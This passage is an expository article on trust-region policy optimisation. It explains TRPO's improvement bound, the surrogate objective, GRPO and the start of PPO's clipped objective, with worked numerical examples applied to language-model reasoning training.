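# Trust-region policy optimisation and the stability of reinforcement learning on data from other policies

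## Policies, rollouts and why update size matters

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making the actions behind good outcomes more probable. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. This training has a reputation for instability because performance can climb for hundreds of updates and then collapse. One standard remedy is a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy from the one that produced the training data. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) gave the idea its best-known form and tested it on Atari games and on simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk.

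Descendants of that algorithm now train language models to reason through mathematics problems. The original argument holds only when the data come from a policy close to the one being trained. That condition is harder to meet with language models, because developers reuse old data to save computing time and sometimes add solutions from a stronger model. How far the argument still applies depends on details of the training loop, so this section describes the loop first.

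### The training loop

Text generation fits easily into the scheme of states and actions. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 options (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a full answer to a prompt.

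The model usually receives a reward only at the end of a response. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer, compares it with the known solution and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Every earlier token earns a reward of zero, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) states, so the model gets one bit of feedback on a response that may be thousands of tokens long. When no program can check the answer, a second network, called a reward model, scores the response by predicting which responses people would prefer.

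One round of training then goes like this:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model. The copy is the behaviour policy, the one that generates the data.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the copy.
3. Score every response.
4. Convert the scores into advantages, which state how much better than average each response or token was.
5. Adjust the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. Do this once, or several times on the same batch.
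6. Discard the batch and start again from the updated model.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, fits the main loop of a working example into about thirty lines of Python. For a sense of scale, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm described below, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions. It sampled 64 responses per question, capped each at 1,024 tokens, and made one parameter update per batch of responses.

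### The quantities involved

The return is the total reward that a rollout collects. Researchers usually discount later rewards in classical control problems but mostly don't in language-model work. If the only reward comes from one pass-or-fail check at the end, the return is 0 or 1, and a model that solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts has an expected return of 0.3 on it.

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s before choosing. Suppose a model partway through a solution chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If one token leads to a right answer 70% of the time and the other 10%, V is 0.4 and the tokens' advantages are +0.3 and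 −0.3.

The importance ratio is an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Weighting by this ratio corrects for data that came from a slightly different policy. If the behaviour policy chose a token 20% of the time and the updated policy would choose it 10% of the time, the token appears twice as often in the old data as it would in data from the updated policy, so each occurrence gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

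A ratio describes only one action, so researchers mostly use total variation and KL divergence to compare whole distributions. For example, the tokens in a three-token vocabulary might have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the behaviour policy μ and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the updated policy π.

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences: ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is the amount of probability that has moved, and it never exceeds 1.
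- KL divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Measured from μ it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.047. Measured from π it is about 0.040. The order matters, a property that Brunskill (2026), in *Policy Gradient II*, points out to students at Stanford.

A change can look much more serious by one measure than by the other. If the third token's probability falls to 0.001 instead of 0.1, and the first token gains the difference, total variation about doubles, to 0.2. The KL divergence from μ rises nearly twentyfold, to about 0.89, because the new policy almost never chooses a token that the behaviour policy chose a fifth of the time.

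Reinforcement learning on language models usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to assign higher probability to example responses. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its loss from 2.30 to 1.61. The loss doesn't include a score for the response, so SFT trains the model to imitate every example, regardless of who wrote it.

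GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, gets its advantages from a comparison within a group. The model answers the same prompt G times, and response i with reward Rᵢ receives

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With 8 responses of which 2 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same value. This is a crude approximation of the advantage defined above, since a wrong answer may contain forty correct lines and one slip, and GRPO makes all of them less likely. But GRPO is simpler than the older algorithm PPO because it does not need the separate network that PPO normally trains to estimate V.

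As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, if all 8 responses are right, or all 8 are wrong, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Problems the model never solves therefore provide no signal, which is a large part of the appeal of adding expert traces, which are worked solutions from a stronger model or a person.

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula. Both methods move the parameters along the gradient of each token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in GRPO it depends on the advantage, so it can be large, small or negative. SFT also trains on a fixed dataset, while GRPO trains on text the model itself generates.

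### Why a large step does lasting damage

In supervised learning the training data are fixed, so an update that damages the model doesn't change the correct examples in the next batch. The damaged model gives those examples a low probability, so their loss is high and the gradient pushes strongly towards raising it again.

In reinforcement learning, a policy collects its own training data. Fragkiadaki (2020) explains the risk in *Natural Policy Gradients*, prepared for a class at Carnegie Mellon. A step that goes too far produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch of data, and performance collapses without recovering.

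In GRPO, a bad update can remove most of the training signal a model needs to recover. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time and answers in groups of 8, about 94% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. Only these mixed groups produce a gradient. If one bad update cuts the success rate to 1%, only about 8% of groups are mixed. The model may still recover from there because it gets a few useful groups, but at a success rate of effectively zero, more sampling doesn't help.

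Very small updates are safer, but they waste most of the data in each batch of rollouts, which takes a lot of time and computation to generate. Researchers therefore look for ways to take the largest step that is still safe, and to take more than one step with each batch.

### Fresh, stale and foreign data

A policy gradient is an average over what the current policy does. Each update changes the policy, so a batch of data is strictly valid for only one update. Data from the policy being trained are on-policy, and data from any other policy are off-policy. In practice, the policy being trained moves away gradually from the one that generated the data.

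Fresh rollouts, which the current model has just generated, match its policy most closely, but even they can be slightly off. Developers usually generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even when they run identical parameters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plots these differences, which are known as the training-inference mismatch.

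Stale rollouts come from an older copy of the model, and staleness is the number of updates made since that copy. Some staleness is routine. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) sample responses to 256 mathematics prompts, split them into minibatches of 64 and make four updates, so the last update uses data from a policy three updates back. How far the policy moves in between depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. *QUATRO* (2026) lists a large learning rate, along with sample reuse, as a cause of drift between the sampling policy and the policy in training.

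Solutions from another model are normally the furthest from the current policy. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains a much smaller model on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, assumes that the current policy is typically much closer to its own previous version than to the outside model. This is plausible because two snapshots of one network a few small updates apart share almost everything, while a different network words its solutions and orders its steps differently. However, a rollout from thousands of updates ago could well be further from the current model than text by a closely related model.

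From here on, "new data" covers all of these: fresh rollouts, stale rollouts and solutions by another model.

Early evidence suggests that the distance between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. One version always sampled from the initial SFT model, the other from the current model. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the two did about equally well at first, but sampling from the current model later did clearly better. This is consistent with an effect of distance, because the current model starts out identical to the SFT model and drifts away from it during training. But the comparison measures final accuracy, and stale data can be less useful without making training unstable.

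### Three restraints that are easy to confuse

Developers use several methods at once to limit how far a policy changes, and the literature uses overlapping terms for them. A small learning rate, a KL penalty towards a reference model and a trust region each limit a different distance.

A small learning rate limits how far the parameters move, but the policy's behaviour can still change a lot. Fragkiadaki and Brunskill both use a policy with two actions and one parameter θ, which picks the first action with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). Lowering θ from 6 to 4 reduces that probability from 0.998 to 0.982, while lowering it from 2 to 0 reduces it from 0.88 to 0.50. The same parameter step changes the probability about 25 times as much in the second case, so no single learning rate suits both.

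Trust regions can matter even at the small learning rates common for language models, around one millionth. Qi and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. Methods with importance ratios but no trust region collapsed. Versions of their own method, which limits the divergence from the policy that generated the data, stayed stable and came close to 100%.

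A KL penalty towards a reference model subtracts β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the reward, where π_ref is a frozen model, often the one that SFT produced, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty usually guards against errors in the reward model, which is only a learned approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit these errors. When a program checks the answers, this risk is smaller and the penalty hinders learning. Yan and colleagues set β to zero. Zhang and colleagues omit the penalty from their main runs because complex reasoning often requires moving far from the starting model.

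A trust region limits how far the new policy can move from the behaviour policy, so the reference point changes with every new batch. Schulman and colleagues maximise an estimate of the new policy's performance, computed from the old policy's data, while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a threshold δ. The estimate is reliable only near the policy that produced the data, so the limit would be needed even with a perfect reward.

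The reference penalty depends on how far the policy is from the reference model, whereas a trust region limits how far each update moves the policy. The two are easy to confuse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reference penalty a "trust-region penalty", and Yan and colleagues credit it and PPO's clipping together with keeping the policy in the trust region of its previous version. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and training has since raised it to 0.9, an update that returns it to 0.5 reduces the reference penalty in that state to zero. But that update moves 0.4 of the probability in one step, which a tight trust region would forbid. Conversely, forty updates of 0.01 each would raise the token from 0.5 to 0.9 with each staying close to its own behaviour policy, while the reference penalty grew throughout.

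Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the restraints by experiment. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. With two updates per batch, dropping the importance ratio as a correction weight made almost no difference. Dropping the clip, which removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond a fixed range, made training unstable. (One GRPO variant stayed stable without it for the 300 steps of the test, so the need isn't universal.)

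With only one update per batch, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed. At that update the current policy and the behaviour policy are the same, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. Fresh data don't limit the size of the next step. Adding a reference penalty with β = 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse, and the reward still fell to zero at around step 900.

That last result is limited evidence about reference penalties in general, because they tried only one value in that test, β = 0.001. In their experiments, a related method with neither ratio nor clip did become stable under a strong enough penalty. The original *DeepSeekMath* run used β = 0.04, forty times as much. It also made one update per batch, so by the same reasoning its clip had no effect, and a learning rate of one millionth and the reference penalty kept the policy from moving too far.

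## The surrogate objective and the guarantee of improvement

The case for trust regions rests on a theorem that compares an old policy μ with a new policy π. Schulman and colleagues proved that π performs at least as well as an estimate computed from μ's data, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. An update that raises the estimate by more than the penalty must therefore improve the policy. In this theory, μ is both the policy that generated the data and the policy that the update starts from.

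To illustrate the derivation, suppose a response has two tokens, each A or B. The old policy picks A with probability 0.4 for each token independently. The reward is 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match, so the expected reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. An update can change the probability of A, but only by the same amount for both tokens. The best such policy picks A with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 0.5.

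### The performance-difference identity

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy. The derivation starts from an exact formula, which Kakade and Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002):

J(π) = J(μ) + Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_μ(s, a).

The inner sum is the new policy's expected advantage in state s, calculated from the old policy's advantages. The outer sum weights each state by ρ_π(s), how often the new policy visits it. A visit at step t counts as γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards.

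The proof works by cancelling terms. On average, the advantage of an action equals the reward it brings, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. If we add up the discounted advantages along a rollout, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the total discounted reward minus the value of the starting state. Averaging over the new policy's rollouts gives J(π) − J(μ).

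The old policy in the example has these values and advantages (with no discount, since the response is only two tokens long):

| State | Value | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| After A | 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| After B | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |

The terms for the response AB sum to 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52, which is its reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.48. The terms for AA sum to 0.12 − 0.60 = −0.48, which is its reward of 0 minus 0.48.

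The weights ρ are unnormalised here, as in Schulman and colleagues' paper, and add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for a discount of 0.99. Kakade and Langford scale the weights to add up to 1, so a factor 1/(1 − γ) appears in front of their sum. They also multiply all values by 1 − γ, which at the same discount makes an advantage 100 times smaller than in Schulman and colleagues' paper. Anyone comparing constants between papers has to check both conventions.

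### The surrogate objective

The identity is hard to use for choosing an update, because ρ_π depends on the new policy. Measuring it would mean generating fresh rollouts from every candidate. Schulman and colleagues replace it with the old policy's state frequencies, which gives the surrogate objective

L(π) = J(μ) + Σ_s ρ_μ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_μ(s, a).

A trainer can estimate the surrogate objective from existing data by multiplying each observed action's advantage by its importance ratio. This corrects the action probabilities but not the state frequencies. Correcting the state frequencies exactly would require multiplying the ratios of all earlier actions, as Murphy's formula does for whole trajectories. The product quickly becomes unmanageable, since a hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800.

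Suppose an update raises both probabilities of A from 0.40 to 0.45. The new policy's expected advantage is +0.01 at the start, −0.05 after an A and +0.05 after a B. The old policy reaches those last two states 40% and 60% of the time, so the predicted gain is 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02. The new policy reaches them 45% and 55% of the time, so the true gain is 0.01 − 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.015.

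Larger steps make the prediction much worse:

| New probability of A | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +0.02 | +0.015 |
| 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.60 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| 1.00 | +0.24 | −0.48 |

Under the old policy, most responses start with B, and choosing A second is useful after a B. When the probability of A rises to 0.9, most responses start with A, so choosing A second usually earns nothing. The surrogate still predicts a gain because it uses the old policy's frequencies. An optimiser that maximised it without a limit would choose A every time and earn nothing. *Muesli* (2021) makes the general point that maximising this kind of estimate on an older policy's data can produce a policy worse than the old one.

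For small steps, however, the surrogate approximates the true performance well. At π = μ, the expected advantage is zero in every state. After a small policy change of size x, the expected advantages and the shift in state frequencies are both proportional to x. The surrogate leaves out only their product, which is proportional to x². It therefore agrees with the true performance to first order, meaning that the two have the same value and slope at the old policy. In the example, both slopes are 0.4 and the surrogate overestimates performance by exactly 2x², which is 0.005 for a step of 0.05 and 0.5 for a step of 0.5.

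Part of the trouble is that the example policy has to change in the same way in every state. If it could choose separately in each state, it could take the action with the positive advantage each time, write A and then B, and always earn 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that an update with no negative expected advantage in any state can't reduce performance, however it changes the state frequencies. They expect approximate methods to leave some states with a negative expected advantage, and then the frequencies matter.

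### Conservative policy iteration

First-order agreement guarantees that a sufficiently small step in the right direction improves the policy, but it doesn't determine how small the step must be. Kakade and Langford were the first to give a step size.

The surrogate objective was developed to repair greedy updates, which switch outright to the action with the highest estimated value. If the value estimates are wrong by at most e, a greedy update can lower performance by up to 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bound allows a drop of 1.98 on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't rule out any possible drop.

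Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, first finds a target policy π′ that usually picks actions with high advantages. Then it moves only part of the way there:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) μ(a|s) + α π′(a|s).

In each state the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and the target with probability α. In the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues use, the bound is

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²,

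where ε is the largest expected advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α, while the penalty grows with α². So if the target policy has a positive expected advantage, averaged over the old policy's states, some α is small enough to guarantee an improvement.

Steps that guarantee improvement can be tiny. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the target policy's average expected advantage is 0.1 in Kakade and Langford's normalised units, their formula gives a step size α of 0.00025. The new policy then follows the target about once in 4,000 actions, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

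Mixtures are also awkward with neural networks. After a hundred updates the policy is a mixture of 101 policies, and a trainer would have to keep all of them or train one network to imitate the mixture. Schulman and colleagues call mixtures "unwieldy and restrictive in practice", and their main theoretical result removes the need for them.

### TRPO's theorem for general policies

Theorem 1 of their paper applies to any two policies. Let α now be the largest total variation between μ and π in any state, and let ε be the largest advantage of any single action, again ignoring its sign. Then

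J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

The proof runs both policies on the same random numbers, a technique called coupling. In the example, the policies share one random number between 0 and 1 for each token. The old policy writes A if the number is below 0.40, and the new one writes A if it is below 0.45. They disagree only when the number falls between 0.40 and 0.45, which happens 5% of the time. In general, two policies whose total variation is at most α can share random numbers so that they disagree with probability at most α in each state.

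The rest takes four steps:

1. The old policy's expected advantage is zero in every state. The new policy picks a different action with probability at most α, and each such change alters the advantage by at most 2ε. So the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αε in size.
2. The two policies can be in different states at step t only if they disagreed earlier. The probability of that is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.
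3. When they are in different states, their expected advantages differ by at most twice 2αε. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most 4αε × (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).
4. Adding up these errors over all steps, with the discount, gives at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

One factor of α comes from the change in actions and the other from the change in states, so the surrogate is wrong only when the policies disagree at least twice in a rollout. In the example, when both tokens change, the old policy's response is BB and the new policy's is AA. Both earn 0, but changing either token alone would have earned 1, so the surrogate counts two gains of 1 when the true gain is 0. With a step of 0.05, both tokens change in 0.25% of responses, which gives the error of 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 found above.

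The constant is 4 here and 2 in the mixture bound, largely because the two bounds define ε differently. Kakade and Langford's ε is an average over the target policy's actions, whereas Theorem 1 uses the single most extreme action. Qi and colleagues also use the most extreme action but restate the theorem with a 2, although the derivation above gives 4.

Schulman and colleagues then switch from total variation to KL divergence, using the fact that the square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence. The bound becomes

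J(π) ≥ L(π) − C × KL_max(μ ‖ π), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²,

where KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any state. A sharper relation, Pinsker's inequality, puts the square of the total variation at no more than half the KL divergence, so it would halve C.

### Why maximising the bound can't reduce performance

Call the right-hand side of the last formula M(π). At the old policy the distance is zero and the surrogate equals the true performance, so M(μ) = J(μ). If π_new maximises M, then

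J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(μ) = J(μ).

The first step follows from the theorem. The second holds because μ was one of the candidates, so the maximum can't be lower than M(μ). The optimiser doesn't need to find the maximum, since any policy with M(π) above M(μ) is an improvement. Repeating the procedure from each new policy gives a sequence of policies that never gets worse. This is an instance of minorisation–maximisation, which replaces a function that is hard to maximise with a lower bound that equals it at the current point. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same procedure with total variation, without converting to KL.

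To try this on the two-token response we need a bound for finite, undiscounted rollouts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive one for rewards between 0 and 1: the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)α² for a response of T tokens. For two tokens that is 4α², which is twice the actual error in the example. (The factor T(T − 1) makes the bound far weaker for long responses.)

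A step of size x from 0.4 then has a guaranteed gain of 0.4x − 4x². This is largest at x = 0.05, the first update in the table, where the guaranteed gain is 0.01 and the true gain is 0.015. It falls to zero at x = 0.1. For the step to 0.9 the lower bound is −0.80, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement, despite the predicted gain of 0.20.

If a trainer repeats the procedure, each update moves the probability of A half the remaining distance to its optimum of 0.5, so it never overshoots. The probability goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875, and the expected reward rises from 0.48 to 0.495, 0.49875 and 0.4997.

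### The cost of the guarantee

In longer problems the penalty is far too large to use. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1,

C = 4 × 1 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600,

so a KL divergence of 0.01 costs 396. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.01 allows a total variation of at most 0.071, and hence an expected advantage of at most 0.14 in any state. The state weights add up to 100, so the predicted gain can't exceed about 14. No update that uses up this KL budget can have a guaranteed improvement.

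Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments used these same values, a discount of 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, but limited the average KL across states instead of the largest. The guaranteed gain would be positive only if the largest KL were below about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than that limit. A discount of 0.999 would raise C to about 4 million. At a discount of 1, which is usual for language models, the formula for C divides by zero, so guarantees there need finite-length bounds like the one above.

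The looseness of the proof only partly explains the size of the penalty. Replacing total variation with KL loosens the bound by a factor of two, but Kakade and Langford report that a two-state problem attains their original mixture bound for every α. A much smaller penalty would therefore need extra assumptions about the problem, such as limits on how strongly one action affects later states.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, uses a fixed KL limit instead, which allows larger steps but without the proof that each one improves the policy.

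### A bound that uses average distance

Theorem 1 depends on the largest distance in any state, while TRPO limits an average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, narrowed this gap with a bound that uses the average:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − (2γε_π / (1 − γ)²) × average TV.

The average is over the states the old policy visits, with weights scaled to sum to 1. The factor ε_π is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state.

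An average over the old policy's states is enough because a new policy can't reach states that the old policy rarely or never visits without first departing from the old policy in a state it does visit. Achiam and colleagues use this to bound how far the state frequencies can shift. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a version for finite responses, where the shift at any token is at most the sum of the average distances at earlier tokens. For the example's step to 0.45, the state frequencies at the second token shift by 0.05 and the largest expected advantage is also 0.05. The bound on the error is therefore 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, which equals the actual error.

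Achiam and colleagues use the average bound to show that if the average KL is at most δ, one trust-region step lowers performance by no more than √(2δ) × γε_π/(1 − γ)². They present this as a principled justification for the constraint, which previously had only a heuristic one.

The result supports limiting the average KL, but not the limits used in practice. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400 times ε_π. The performance-difference identity already rules out any loss above 100 times ε_π, because the state weights add up to 100. The new bound is informative only when δ is below about 0.00005. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) concludes that TRPO "cannot be considered safe" despite its efficiency. The case for TRPO's usual step sizes is therefore empirical. Schulman and colleagues found that it tended to improve steadily in practice.

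### The three premises

The guarantee that performance never falls depends on three premises about the data and the update:

- Old-policy states: the states in the surrogate come from the old policy, in the proportions in which it visits them.
- Exact old-policy advantages: the advantages are those of the old policy, and they contain no error.
- Distance bounded in every state: the penalty or limit covers the largest distance between the policies, including in states that the data don't contain.

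If the states don't come from the old policy, the surrogate may not match the true objective even to first order. Suppose the first tokens in the example came from another policy that writes A 90% of the time, and the trainer still used the old policy's correct advantages. The surrogate would then predict a loss of 0.03 from raising the probability of A to 0.45, although the true effect is a gain of 0.015. A smaller step wouldn't help, because the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign. Murphy gives a version of the average bound for data from other policies, with a penalty for the distance from those policies.

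The second premise can fail in two ways, the first being that the advantages may belong to a different policy. If an expert finished every response in the example with a second token that differs from the first, both opening tokens would lead to a reward of 1 and have an advantage of zero. Under the old policy, which often fails to finish correctly, opening with A has an advantage of +0.12.

The advantage estimates may also be inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues assume exact values in their proof, whereas Kakade and Langford allow for sampling error by estimating the average advantage of the target policy and stopping when that estimate is too small. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that when a model approximates the values, its errors can corrupt updates and cause oscillation or divergence even with unlimited data.

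The third premise is the hardest to check, because a trainer can measure distances only in the states that appear in a batch. A state that occurs once in a million rollouts barely affects the average distance, yet the policy may have changed completely there. The average bound relaxes this premise by replacing the largest distance with the average. But ε_π is still a maximum over all states, so a large expected advantage in a rare state can make the penalty large.

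## Two ways to enforce a trust region: a constraint and a clip

The penalty in Theorem 1 permits only tiny steps, so TRPO replaces it with a limit. Schulman and colleagues could have kept the penalty and lowered its coefficient, but they found it hard to choose a coefficient that worked robustly. TRPO's update is instead

maximise L(π) subject to average KL(μ ‖ π) ≤ δ,

where the average runs over the states that the old policy μ visits.

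A limit on the KL divergence is easier to set than a penalty because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Near the old policy, the surrogate objective is roughly a straight line with slope g, and the KL divergence is roughly a parabola, ½Fx² for a parameter change x. A penalty with coefficient β gives a step of g/(βF), so if the advantages become ten times as large, the step becomes ten times as long and the KL divergence a hundred times as large. A constraint that keeps the KL divergence at or below δ gives a step of √(2δ/F), whatever the size of g.

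The constraint limits the average KL divergence instead of the maximum because limiting the maximum is impractical. Doing so would require a separate constraint for every possible state, including states that no rollout has reached.

### How TRPO computes a step

TRPO first generates data with the current policy. Schulman and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The single-path method runs ordinary rollouts and scores each action by the rewards that followed it. The vine method returns to selected states and tries several actions from each, using the same random numbers for every continuation. This gives much less noisy advantage estimates but needs more simulation and a system that can be reset to any state. (Text generation allows this, since a model can continue any partial response as often as needed.)

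The update itself has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the surrogate objective on the batch.
2. Approximate the average KL divergence by ½xᵀFx. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly changes in the parameters alter the policy's action probabilities.
3. Solve Fs = g to get a direction s.
4. Multiply s by √(2δ / sᵀFs), the length at which the approximate KL divergence equals δ.
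5. Check the actual surrogate and the actual KL divergence on the batch. If the surrogate hasn't improved or the KL divergence exceeds δ, shorten the step and check again. This is a backtracking line search.

The two-token example shows why the line search is needed. Suppose the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the only parameter. A starting probability of 0.40 corresponds to θ = −0.405. Then F is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a limit of δ = 0.01 gives a step of √(0.02/0.24) = 0.289. That step would raise the probability of A to 0.471, but the actual KL divergence would be 0.0102, just over the limit. If the line search halves the step, the probability becomes 0.435 and the expected reward rises from 0.480 to 0.492.

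The approximation can be much worse than this. For the same kind of policy at θ = 6, where the first action has probability 0.998, F is only 0.0025 and the computed step is 2.8. Lowering θ by that much produces an actual KL divergence of 0.032, three times the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance".

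Solving Fs = g directly is impractical for a neural network because the Fisher matrix F is too large. Schulman and colleagues' Atari network had only 33,500 parameters, which is small by today's standards, but its Fisher matrix would have 1.1 billion entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of F with a vector and never builds the matrix. Each product takes about as much computation as one gradient, and ten products were enough. Schulman and colleagues computed them on a tenth of the data, so all ten together took about as much computation as the gradient itself.

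The direction s is the natural gradient, which Kakade introduced for policies more than a decade before TRPO. If we limit the squared change in the parameters instead of the KL divergence, the same problem gives the ordinary gradient. Kakade's method multiplies s by a fixed step size, which amounts to a fixed penalty coefficient. TRPO instead recalculates the step size at every update so that the policy changes by about the same amount each time.

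### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested whether this difference matters on three simulated robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Their policies were small networks with 364, 4,806 and 8,206 parameters respectively. The reward was mainly for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Training ran for 200 updates, each using 50,000 simulation steps for the swimmer and a million for the others. As an easy check, they also used the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart.

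Both versions of TRPO solved all four problems and found the best solutions, averaged over five runs. The natural gradient with a fixed step size did well on the pole and the swimmer but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even though Schulman and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and kept the best one. This method differs from single-path TRPO only in how it sets the step length, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that choice. Two methods that search without gradients, the cross-entropy method and covariance matrix adaptation, did poorly on the larger problems.

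"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also tested a constraint on the maximum KL divergence instead of the average. This version learned somewhat more slowly but reached similar results. It was practical only on the pole-balancing task, whose policy had six parameters, so the result is weak evidence that using the average is harmless in large networks.

The Atari results were more mixed. TRPO learned to play seven games from raw images in 500 updates, which took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The baselines were deep Q-learning, which learns the values of actions, and a method that trains a network on the output of a slow tree search.

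| Game | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine | Deep Q-learning | Tree search and supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,425 | 860 | 4,092 | 5,702 |
| Breakout | 10.8 | 34.2 | 168 | 380 |
| Enduro | 535 | 431 | 470 | 741 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,974 | 7,733 | 1,952 | 20,025 |
| Seaquest | 1,909 | 788 | 1,705 | 2,995 |
| Space Invaders | 568 | 450 | 581 | 692 |

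Single-path TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, and neither version of TRPO beat the tree-search method on any of them. Each TRPO score comes from one run, and Schulman and colleagues warn that results vary substantially between runs. The table supports their claim that one method can handle both robots and games, but it is not enough to rank the methods.

### What the practical version gives up

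TRPO meets the first of the theorem's three premises, since it collects fresh data from the old policy before every update. It doesn't meet the other two, because its advantages are noisy estimates from sampled rewards and its distance limit applies to an average over sampled states rather than to each state.

The line search confirms that the surrogate rose and that the KL divergence stayed below δ on the batch, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, so the true performance can still fall. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the average KL divergence also nearly always stayed within the intended limit on rollouts that TRPO hadn't used for the update.

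### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to get TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps. Their algorithm, PPO, changes the objective so that an update gains nothing by moving an importance ratio too far. For an action with ratio r and advantage A, the objective is

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

averaged over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. (This ε is the clip range, usually 0.2, and has nothing to do with the ε in Theorem 1.)

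With ε = 0.2, there are four ways for a ratio to leave the range:

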